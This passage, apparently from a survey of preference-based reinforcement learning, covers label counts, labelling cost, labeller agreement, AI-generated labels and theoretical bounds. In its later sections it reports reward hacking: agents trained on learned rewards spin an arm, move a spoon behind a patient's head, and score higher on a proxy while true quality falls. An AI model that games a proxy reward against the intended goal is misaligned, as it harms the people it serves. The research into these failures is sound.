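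That figure excludes the labels for the earlier tasks. Suppose a task normally takes 2,000 labels and the pretrained model brings this down to 100, but pretraining used 2,000 labels on each of ten tasks. Pretraining would then reduce the total number of labels only from the eleventh new task onward. It therefore makes sense for a laboratory that teaches one robot many related skills, or when a program can label the earlier tasks instead of people. Nabail and colleagues cite the dependence on a pretrained reward model as a reason to test UBP2 without one.

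### Learning what can happen before learning what is wanted

Pretraining can be done without labels. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, start with recordings of a simulated robot exploring aimlessly. Their method uses these recordings to learn how often the robot will visit each state if it takes a given action now and then follows a given policy, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each state's expected visits multiplied by its reward, so a learner that can predict visits can evaluate the policy for any reward function without further practice.

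Storing a prediction for every pair of states would be impossible, so two networks compress it. One turns a state into a list of numbers B(s), and the other turns a state and an action into a list F of the same length. Their product, F·B, approximates the expected visits. A task is then a single list of numbers z, typically a few hundred, with

reward = z·B(s) and expected return = F(s, a, z)·z

The labels only have to determine z. For each comparison, the learner averages B over each clip, and training turns z towards the preferred clip's average and away from the other's. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Bayesian methods, but the features are learned from unlabelled behaviour instead of chosen by a designer. As long as the networks stay fixed, the loss has no suboptimal local minimum where the search for z could get stuck. A second stage then adjusts the networks together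 with z so that they describe the chosen task more accurately.

With 2,000 scripted labels, the agent averaged 763 out of a possible 1,000 on four tasks for the two-legged walker, compared with 254 for the best earlier offline method. On the four-legged robot, it averaged 847, compared with 631. Cutting the labels to 200 lowered its score on the four-legged robot by only about 10 per cent. When Yang and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model with the same pretrained networks, they got 601 for the walker, so most of the gain over earlier methods on the walker came from the pretraining rather than the new way of using labels.

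The method can't make up for behaviour that is missing from the recordings. In a task where a point moves around a square, the agent scored between 598 and 927 when the goal was in one of three corners, but only 6 when it was in the bottom right corner, which rarely appeared in the recordings. On three sets of human-labelled data, the method's advantage over earlier methods was much smaller than on the walker. It scored 89 on one pen-handling task, where the best earlier method in the comparison scored 75. It scored 70 against 76 on another pen-handling task, and 71 against 70 on pressing a button.

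### Ten labels and a video model

VOTP, a method by Luu and colleagues, uses the fewest labels of all. It starts with ten labelled pairs and predicts labels for 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled ones. To do this, it uses a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. SURF instead uses the reward model it is training, which has had little training after ten labels. VOTP's pretrained network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips that show similar movements get similar lists.

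To transfer the labels, VOTP uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving piles of earth into holes with as little carrying as possible. The labelled clips are the piles, the unlabelled clips are the holes, and the distance between two clips is the difference between their lists. Suppose there is one labelled pair, in which the person preferred clip G to clip D, and one unlabelled pair, X and Y. Each clip has a weight of one half. The very cheapest plan would normally send all of G's weight to one clip and all of D's to the other, but VOTP uses a faster, approximate calculation that spreads the weight out. It might produce this plan:

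| | To X | To Y |
|---|---|---|
| From G | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| From D | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that X resembles the better clip and Y the worse one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The evidence for the reverse is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is 0.15. Dividing it by the largest possible difference, 0.25, gives a score of 0.6, so VOTP predicts that the person would prefer X. With ten labelled pairs, it adds up the evidence from all of them and discards any prediction whose score is too close to zero.

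The agent then trains offline, from recordings alone. Averaged over four sets of recordings of each kind, the results were:

| Source of the reward | Walking and hopping (score) | Robot arm (success) |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero at every step) | 50 | 51% |
| Ten labels | 65 | 31% |
| Ten labels with SURF | 61 | 49% |
| Ten labels with VOTP | 93 | 68% |
| Ten labels plus true answers for the other pairs | 92 | 73% |
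| True reward | 94 | 71% |

VOTP comes close to the true reward in both columns. Part of this comes from the recordings. An agent with no reward information (first row) roughly copies them, and on the robot arm this already succeeds half the time. Ten labels alone made the arm worse, presumably because a poor reward model led the agent away from behaviour that was already fairly good. Compared with no reward information, VOTP's ten labels and video model together add about 16 percentage points on the arm, and considerably more in walking and hopping.

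The labels VOTP inferred agreed with the true reward for 90 to 99 per cent of pairs on six of the seven datasets tested. On the seventh, where the task is to sweep a puck into a hole, only 67 per cent agreed, but the agent still did almost as well as one trained on true labels. Accurate labels matter less when the recordings leave little room for improvement.

Most of these experiments used scripted labels, but Luu and colleagues repeated seven of them with labels from people. Four people with no robotics background labelled the robot-arm clips, and the walking and hopping labels came from an earlier study. With human labels, the average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5. Nearly all of the drop was on the two-legged walker, where one score fell from 108 to 91 and another from 66 to 59. On the four arm tasks, the scores with human and scripted labels were within two percentage points of each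 other.

Finally, they taught a real robot arm to lift a banana with five human labels and to open a drawer with ten. The arm succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the banana and seven of ten with the drawer. When the reward model was trained on the human labels alone, the arm succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task. Before collecting any labels, they had steered the arm by keyboard through 40 to 50 attempts at each task, about half of them successful.

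## What labels cost and how reliable people are

Luu and colleagues used ten labels to teach a robot arm to open a drawer, but that count excludes the time they spent steering the arm by keyboard. A label count also treats a glance at one picture the same as a minute spent on two long recordings. To compare how much work methods require from people, one has to convert labels into hours and money, and allow for wrong answers.

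### The 2017 estimate

Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game take about five hours of work, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label. A day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since even free labels would only have cut the total cost from $61 to $25.

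Five hours for 5,000 labels means 3.6 seconds per query, near the fast end of the measured range. At 5 seconds, the same labels take almost seven hours and cost $50. The estimate also covers only the time people spend answering. A fuller formula is

total cost = F + n × k × w × (s + i) / (3,600 × u)

Here n is the number of usable labels the project needs, k the number of people who judge each pair, and w the hourly wage. A query takes s seconds to watch and answer, plus i seconds of waiting, and a share u of the queries yields a usable label. F is the fixed cost of writing instructions, training the judges and building the labelling tool. The 2017 estimate amounts to setting F and i to 0, and k and u to 1.

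### Longer clips and better-paid judges

Suppose a judge watches two clips side by side and then needs 2 seconds to decide. The table shows what 5,000 labels would cost at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and at $50 an hour, an assumed wage for an expert:

| Clip length | Time per query | Cost at $7.25 an hour | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | $35 | $243 |
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | $121 | $833 |
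| 1 minute | 62 seconds | $624 | $4,306 |

At the expert's wage, labelling even the shortest clips costs about ten times as much as the computing did in 2017, so a method that halves the number of labels is valuable. One-minute clips take about 18 times as long to judge as the shortest ones, but a strict choice between two clips still gives at most one bit of information. If the average comparison of short clips gives more than about 0.06 bits, short clips are better value, unless people need a longer clip to understand what is happening.

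Experts are affordable when there is little left to learn from them. Katz and colleagues' air taxi model needed 15 minutes of expert time, which would cost only $50 even at $200 an hour.

### Minutes instead of queries

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed several kinds of feedback on a simulated racing car. Their method, DROPJ, learns a simulator from recorded driving. A person drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes, then compares clips of the driving. The resulting reward model guides the car's planning. The times below come from one labeller:

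| Feedback | Seconds per query | Labels behind the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one moment as new road, old road or grass | 1.66 | 2,205 |
| Comparison without ties | 7.09 | 500 |
| Comparison with ties | 7.36 | 500 |
| Comparison with ties, plus whether each clip is safe | 7.88 | 500 |

A second labeller averaged 6.4, 7.5 and 8.1 seconds on the three kinds of comparison. Each clip showed only 20 time steps, about 0.6 seconds of driving at the speed the person had played. Answers still took longer than in 2017, perhaps because the learned simulator sometimes draws the scene wrongly.

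A comparison takes more than four times as long as a rating. In 20 minutes, a person can give about 170 comparisons or 720 ratings. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore plot performance against minutes of feedback, because plotting it against the number of queries would make comparisons look more efficient than they are. With 20 minutes of feedback or more, cars trained on comparisons still did considerably better than cars trained on ratings that had taken the same time.

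The safety question added only half a second. If just one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1, and if both are safe, the preferred clip gets 0.75. Cars trained with the safety question drove onto the grass less often but covered less new road.

People can spend more time waiting for clips than rating them. In ReQueST, an earlier method that the researchers compared with DROPJ, the computer searches for informative clips and took over three minutes to produce each one. The ReQueST car with the best overall results required 102 minutes of rating and 242 minutes of waiting. With DROPJ, the person spent five minutes driving in the learned simulator instead.

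These totals leave out the recordings used to build the simulator, for which the researchers played 600 episodes of the original game. If each episode took 30 seconds, as in the learned simulator, that is five hours of play for about one hour of labelling. Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that such recordings already exist, which may be true for a company that keeps driving logs. They found that a simulator built from only 25 episodes still worked surprisingly well.

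### Discarded and repeated answers

Both DROPJ labellers went through the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them, often because of flaws in the simulated pictures. If skipping a pair takes as long as judging it, the skips raise the cost of a usable label by about 40 per cent.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had 2,033 people judge pairs of clips of a two-legged walker that was learning to stand, walk or run. They sent out 200 pairs per round to be sure of 100 usable ones, and fifty people judged each pair. In the worst round, "cannot tell" was the most common answer for 27 pairs. People gave about 280,000 answers in all, while each of the three tasks used 1,000 labels. At five seconds per answer, the 280,000 answers amount to roughly 390 hours of work.

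Fifty opinions per pair are useful for studying the judges, but someone who only wants to train an agent is usually better off spending the money on new pairs. If each person is wrong about a random fifth of the pairs, the majority vote of three people on one pair gives at most 0.52 bits of information, while single answers on three different pairs give up to 0.83 bits in total.

### How well people agree

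Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It was about 0.1 in the first round, when the walker moved almost at random, and 0.45 in the last. People agreed more once the clips showed something like standing or walking.

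Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed did not help. After the first round, the researchers trained agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 with the least. On a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward, walking agents scored 0.56 with the most agreement, 0.87 with random pairs and 0.49 with the least agreement. Standing followed the same pattern. For running, the pairs with the most agreement did slightly better than random ones, but the difference was within normal variation between runs. Pairs that everyone judges alike are probably the easy ones, so they add little information for training the reward model.

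The two DROPJ labellers agreed much more, perhaps because both knew the rules well. Of the pairs that both answered, they agreed on 98 per cent of those with at least one unsafe clip and on 77 per cent of the rest. Most disagreements were about debatable driving, such as an awkward manoeuvre.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed some answers on purpose. When they altered 60 per cent of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car trained with the safety question drove only a little worse. It was less robust to altered answers about unsafe clips, withstanding them to some extent up to an error rate of 10 per cent but failing above 15 per cent. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows which answers are wrong.

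A preliminary test used an ensemble of reward models to catch slips. The program asks the person to check an answer if it differs too much from the ensemble's prediction or if the models' predictions conflict. The test found clear oversights. But a surprising answer may also be correct, in which case it is among the most useful labels in the set, so a program should query such answers rather than delete them.

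### Misunderstandings and fatigue

Collecting more answers can average out random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, such as penalizing deaths, which misled Ibarz and colleagues' agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Dandekar and colleagues found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do, so instructions should describe the agent's abilities as well as the goal.

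Training a large crowd of labelers is expensive. Metcalf and colleagues' participants gave 138 answers each on average, or about 12 minutes of work at five seconds an answer, so ten minutes of paid training would have nearly doubled the cost of their labor. With a small team, each person's training cost is spread over more labels, but members have to work longer and may tire. The busiest participant gave 1,897 answers, more than two and a half hours of judging at the same speed.

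The evidence on fatigue is thin. People in the study by Kharyal and colleagues reported a low workload, but they rated only a hundred or so clips per task, so this is weak evidence about fatigue by the thousandth rating. Metcalf and colleagues let people stop whenever they liked, which should limit fatigue, but paid them per pair, based on the expected time, which gives people a reason to hurry.

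### A crowd against a script

Metcalf and colleagues collected the crowd's answers to find out whether scripted labels are a fair substitute. For each task, one agent learned from the crowd's majority votes and another from the script's answers. Each received its last labels at step 190,000 and then trained to step 500,000. The scores are averages over each period, relative to an agent trained on the true reward:

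| Task | Crowd, to step 190,000 | Script, to step 190,000 | Crowd, afterwards | Script, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on scripted labels scored almost equally until the labelling ended, and then those trained on scripted labels scored higher. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the behaviour is close to the goal. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the same true reward produced both the scripted labels and the scores. An agent that stands in a way people like, but that the benchmark doesn't reward, would score badly. The researchers also noticed that the agent people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

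After the first round of labels on identical clips, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored higher than those trained on the script's: 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The crowd labeled many pairs as ties, which the script never did. When two clips of aimless flailing differ by a tiny amount of reward, a script labels one as better, and the reward model then has to learn a difference that hardly matters.

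The crowd and the script gave the same answer on 75 per cent of the first walking pairs but only 58 per cent of the running pairs, yet the gap between the agents trained on their answers was smaller for running. How often people agree with the true reward therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an agent trained on their answers will do as well as one trained on the script's. Kharyal and colleagues similarly found that people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, but agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on scripted ones.

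This suggests, as a rough rule, that label counts from experiments with scripts are a fair guide to how many human labels produce recognisable behaviour, but are too low for a near-perfect benchmark score.

### Programs that imitate human weaknesses

*B-Pref* makes scripted labels more realistic by giving the program one human weakness at a time:

- The noisy judge follows the logistic choice model, so it is often wrong about close pairs.
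- The mistaken judge gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- The skipping judge refuses a pair if both clips earn less than a tenth of what the agent currently averages over that length of time.
- The tying judge calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than that same amount.
- The short-sighted judge gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about two thirds of the weight.

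*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), by some of the researchers from the crowd study, gives figures for PEBBLE on a task in which a simulated robot arm presses a button. With 10,000 labels, the average score over training, relative to an agent with the true reward, was:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.66 |
| Short-sighted | 0.67 |
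| Skipping | 0.63 |
| Mistaken | 0.47 |

The scores with the perfect judge had a standard deviation of 0.26 over ten runs, so the differences among the first three judges are negligible. The mistakes lowered the score by almost 30 per cent. Wrong answers do more harm than skipped pairs because they push the reward in the wrong direction, while a skipped pair only leaves the learner with one label fewer. *B-Pref* also reports that PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did poorly with judges that gave wrong answers. On the four-legged robot, the judge that skipped pairs and the judge that declared ties both produced better agents than the perfect judge did, which fits the crowd's success with ties.

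Katz and colleagues' air taxi model tolerated a 10 per cent error rate, but it had only two unknowns. A neural network has far more, so it can fit individual mistakes. Replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05 helped only slightly in *B-Pref*. Training the reward model to predict the robot's next state as well worked better. One version of this method raised PEBBLE's average score over several tasks, label budgets and kinds of judge from 0.53 to 0.68, and the benefit was especially large when the labels contained errors.

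Unlike a person, the mistaken judge gets easy pairs wrong as often as hard ones, which makes its labels harder to learn from. However, its mistakes follow no pattern, so they are easier to learn from than a person's in that respect. None of the five programs simulates a person who misunderstands the task.

### Few researchers test with other people

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 studies of preference learning published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those that had, only 41 per cent included non-experts, or at most nine studies. None gave enough information about who the participants were.

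Authors may need fewer labels than strangers would. Muslimani and Taylor ran a study with 16 participants, but 12 had a background in AI or machine learning. Researchers therefore know little about how many labels an ordinary user would need.

### Labels from AI models

An AI model can also compare two clips or texts and pick the better one. It doesn't need a true reward, so it can judge tasks for which no one could write a script. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) describes a 2023 summarisation experiment by a different Lee and colleagues, in which labels from an off-the-shelf language model worked about as well as human ones. *RMBoost* (2024) describes such labels as noisier than people's. Noisier labels can still work equally well if they are cheap enough to collect in larger numbers.

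How cheap they must be depends on the error rate. Suppose a person on the minimum wage takes 7.09 seconds per comparison, as in the car-racing study, and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Each answer then costs 1.4 cents and carries at most 0.53 bits. An AI label is the better buy if it costs less than this:

| AI error rate | Most bits per label | AI labels that replace one human label | Break-even price per AI label |
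|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.4 cents |
| 20% | 0.28 | 1.9 | 0.7 cents |
| 30% | 0.12 | 4.5 | 0.3 cents |

If the human judge is an expert at $50 an hour, the break-even prices are about seven times as high.

The calculation holds only if the AI model's errors are random. If the model always picks the robot that moves faster, a reward model trained on a million of its labels will also favour speed, and the agent will learn to rush. A small sample of human labels can reveal this. Labelling 200 of the same pairs takes a person about 24 minutes and costs about $3 at the minimum wage. If the person and the AI model agree on 80 per cent of them, the true rate of agreement is probably within six percentage points of that. The pairs on which they differ are worth watching one by one, because a pattern among them would suggest that the errors aren't random, which matters more than the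 rate of agreement.

In robotics, a pretrained model can also extend a few human labels to many more pairs, as VOTP does with a video model. *PRIMT*, a 2025 method, is meant to reduce human labelling and the problem of ambiguous queries. It combines AI judgements based on more than one kind of input, where earlier methods relied on one, and uses AI models to create trajectories.

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a person or an AI model to compare pairs of clips of a robot moving through a crowd. If only one clip has a collision, the other gets a label of 0.9. If both or neither have one, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal gets about 0.7, adjusted slightly for how often the robot comes too close to pedestrians. Chen and colleagues report that robots trained this way outperformed earlier methods.

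These labels cost almost nothing, but writing the rules brings back the problem of writing a reward by hand. The adjustment for closeness is at most 0.08, so a robot that gets one centimetre further by repeatedly brushing past people still wins the comparison, with a label of at least 0.62. A pedestrian judging the same two clips might well choose the other one.

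## When a reward that fits the labels gives a good policy

Cheap, accurate labels are useful only if an agent trained with a reward model that fits them also behaves well. For simple kinds of reward, theorists have proved when this happens and roughly how many labels it takes. Experiments with neural networks show that a reward model can predict nearly every held-out label and still produce a robot arm that spins on the spot when used for training.

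### Four times the labels for half the error

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner fits the weights to n comparisons with the cross-entropy loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that the error in the weights is then very likely to be below about

(C / γ) × √(d / n)

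where C is a constant and γ depends on how lopsided the comparisons can be. Each answer is a noisy measurement, and averaging noisy measurements shrinks the error with the square root of their number. The n answers also have to settle d weights, which leaves roughly n/d answers for each. If 100 comparisons leave an error of 0.2, it takes 400 to reach 0.1 and 1,600 to reach 0.05. A reward with twice as many features needs twice as many comparisons for the same error.

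The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at g, the largest reward that the learner allows any option to have:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(g) + exp(−g))

The slope is 0.25 at g = 0 and 0.0066 at g = 5. The number of labels grows as 1/γ², so the bound for g = 5 requires about 1,400 times as many labels as the bound for g close to 0. When one option nearly always wins, a comparison gives little information about the size of the gap. An option that is ahead by 5 wins 99.3 per cent of the time and one that is ahead by 6 wins 99.8 per cent, and telling these apart would take many hundreds of answers. A few dozen are enough to tell a gap of 1, which wins 73 per cent of the time, from no gap. The bound treats every comparison as the most lopsided one possible, so it overstates the number of labels needed when many pairs are close.

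### Coverage and pessimism

This bound only counts errors that affect the kinds of pairs people compared. If a delivery robot crossed the same amount of grass in every clip, the weight on grass can be completely wrong without adding to the error. The robot may then choose its route based on that weight.

Suppose people have compared routes A and B 1,000 times, but have compared route C with A only once. C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, so C had a 27 per cent chance of winning that comparison. If C won, the best-fitting reward puts C well above A, and the robot takes C. Another 1,000 comparisons of A with B would not correct the mistake.

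Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many labels there are. In their four-action example, a policy chosen to maximise the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for every n above 1. They propose a pessimistic estimate. The learner keeps all the weights that fit the labels nearly as well as the best ones, scores each policy by the least favourable of these weights, and picks the policy with the highest score. One comparison gives very little information about route C, so some of the weights kept give C a very low reward, and the robot stays on A or B. In the four-action example, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

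The general guarantee multiplies the error bound by a coverage factor, which is small if the labelled pairs varied in the features that matter for the best policy. The labels don't have to cover bad behaviour equally well. If they don't cover the best policy, the learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor. Similar bounds hold when people compare whole trajectories.

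Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of labels, so deep learning needs a substitute for the pessimistic estimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that one substitute is the penalty often used in training language models, which keeps the policy close to where it started. The theory gives a reason to use such penalties, but the experimental evidence for them is mixed, as the results on overoptimisation below show.

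### Agents that collect their own comparisons

An agent that learns online can try route C again and ask about it, so it can repair poor coverage. Novoseller, Sui and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep one posterior over the rewards and another over how the environment responds to actions. In each round, the learner

1. draws a reward function and a model of the environment from the posteriors, and computes the best policy for that draw;
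2. does the same with a second, independent draw;
3. runs both policies and asks the person which trajectory was better;
4. updates both posteriors.

While the posteriors are wide, the two policies differ and the agent explores. As the posteriors narrow, both policies approach the best one. The researchers measure regret, which is how much total reward the two policies lose compared with the best policy, and prove that the average regret per round eventually goes to zero. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a person who judges by summed reward with logistic errors. It doesn't bound the number of rounds this takes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, warn that the number could grow exponentially with trajectory length.

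Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number of labels. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it runs a tournament between the actions. It tries two of them, following each with the policy already learned for the remaining steps, and gets a label for which trajectory was better. With a simulator that can start in any state, it needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and ε the shortfall the designer will accept. Without such a simulator, the agent first has to learn to reach each state, so the algorithm gives it an artificial reward for arriving there.

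The guarantee assumes that the better of two policies wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin that grows with the difference in expected return. This can be false even when the judge is accurate. If one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, and another always earns 0.01, the first has ten times the expected return. But a judge who always picks the trajectory with the higher return will prefer the second policy's 90 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues show that such preferences can form a cycle, in which each of three policies usually loses to the next.

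### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for a wide range of problems an agent that learns from comparisons doesn't need more practice than one that learns from numerical rewards, even though a comparison contains less information. They put an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions all give it roughly the same reward. If they do, the interface supplies that reward without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward and removes the functions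 that no longer fit.

The agent needs exactly as much practice as it would with true rewards. The number of labels depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how long the agent trains. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that see only the total reward for each trajectory, and gives a version for preferences with the same guarantee.

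The interface has to know the exact formula that links reward gaps to choices. If it is unsure between two formulas, there are tasks in which no number of answers can identify the best policy. The same is true if the judge never errs, because the size of a gap can only be inferred from how often the judge errs. The formula's slope must also stay above some minimum α, and the number of labels grows with 1/α². Two 20-step trajectories with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step can differ by up to 20 in total reward, and the logistic curve is so flat there that 1/α² is about 2 × 10¹⁷. In practice, a person who sees the same pair fifty times will also remember the first answer, so the repeated answers won't be independent.

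When preferences are inconsistent, no reward function can represent them. In that case, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Such a policy always exists, although it may have to act partly at random.

How the agent explores also matters. A common principle is optimism, which favours options that might turn out to be good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this can fail even when a question has only three possible answers, one good and two bad. Because the agent is unsure how the bad answers compare with the good one, it keeps asking the person to compare the two bad answers with each other, which gives it no information about the good one. With a probability of at least 16 per cent, the policy stays poor for exp(r/β)/2 queries, where r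 is the highest possible reward and β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting policy. If r is ten times β, that is about 11,000 queries.

Li and Yan compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, which improves along with it. Always comparing with the starting policy doesn't solve the problem, because the new answer nearly always wins if the starting policy is bad. They prove that with their method the regret depends polynomially, not exponentially, on all the quantities in the problem. The proof covers a single repeated choice with no sequence of states.

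### How far the bounds are from real label counts

On a 10 × 10 grid with four moves and trajectories of 20 steps, Xu and colleagues' algorithm needs about 320 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, if a shortfall of 10 per cent of the maximum return is acceptable. Their analysis counts each square at each time step as a separate state, so S is 2,000. Their lower bound for the hardest tasks of this size is SA/ε², or 800,000 comparisons.

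Knox and colleagues' delivery game was also played on a 10 × 10 grid, where about 180 human labels were always enough for a near-optimal policy. This is consistent with the lower bound, which allows every move in every state to have its own unrelated reward. In the delivery game, the reward depends on a few features, such as the road surface and the sheep, so one label gives information about the reward in many squares. The number of unknowns in the reward is a better guide to the number of labels needed than the number of states is.

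Two results from 2026 extend the theory without closing this gap. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, drop the assumption of a finite number of states. They assume that rewards and movements are smooth functions of the state and action, much as a Gaussian process does, and that the person gives one answer per pair of trajectories. The average regret over K rounds then falls in proportion to

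K^(−(b − 1)² / (2b(b + 1))), with b = 1 + 2ν/m

where ν measures how smooth the functions are and m is how many numbers describe a state and action together. For ν = 2.5 and m = 5, b is 2 and the average regret falls with the twelfth root of K, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many labels. Only for extremely smooth functions does the bound approach the familiar factor of four. Pavlovic and colleagues were nonetheless the first to prove that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in this setting at all, with an algorithm whose running time stays manageable.

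In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluate only the final policy, so their agent can behave badly while it learns. It builds its initial posteriors from offline labels, then runs a variant of dueling posterior sampling. After K online labels, the final policy's shortfall is at most on the order of √(S²AH³/K). For the same grid, with S now equal to 100, that means about 80 million labels. If the rater is competent, the bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of offline labels, at a rate that doesn't depend on the size of the task. That seems too favourable to use as a forecast. In simulations with the mountain car and a small swimming task, more offline labels and more competent raters improved the result. The method requires a known or estimated value for the rater's competence.

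### Correct predictions from the wrong features

The theory assumes that the learner already has the right features. A neural network has to find them, and it may settle on others that happen to predict the labels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 scripted comparisons each. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true rewards:

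| Task | Held-out labels predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two match while the spoon is in front of the face. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In Reacher, good clips happened to contain slightly faster joint movements, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

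The agents had learned to score well on the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning agent scored 45 on the learned reward and −43 on the true reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored 3 and −6.

The label count overstates how much information the data contained. The 324 trajectories form exactly 52,326 pairs, but their full ranking fits into about 2,240 bits. More labels of this kind would not have added an example of a spoon behind a head to the reward model's training data. The labels were also collected offline, whereas with online labels people would have seen the spinning arm and marked it down, as happens with the endless rallies in Pong.

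Changing the reward model's inputs helped more than adding labels. In Reacher, results improved steadily as the researchers removed inputs that had nothing to do with the true reward, such as joint speeds. In the itch-scratching task, more data and a larger network did not solve the problem, but adding one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch improved results drastically. Leaving out a relevant input made results worse. In a further feeding experiment, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the reward model had no information about the food, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information. The reward model may therefore need more information than the agent does.

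### New agents on a finished reward

When labels are collected online, such mistakes can stay hidden until a new agent trains from scratch on the frozen reward. McKinney and colleagues found that more practice between labels made the finished Half-Cheetah reward worse for new agents. They trained ten reward models for each amount of practice and five new agents on each model, so the trend isn't the result of one unlucky run. However, it did not appear in their small grid task, and the true reward in Half-Cheetah is very simple, so the cause may differ in harder tasks.

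They argue that a method should be called policy learning if its reward only works for the original agent, because the reward function is then just an aid to training.

### How labels limit optimisation

Even a single agent can train for too long on a frozen reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models, using a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true quality and used it to label pairs of responses for training smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one.

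They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d now stands for the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality from best-of-n follows

gain = d (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it has vanished, although the reward model's own score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gives a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

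With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted labels hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that number, more labels raised the peak in true quality and reduced the later decline. Using four times as many labels improved true quality substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not improve it. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels.

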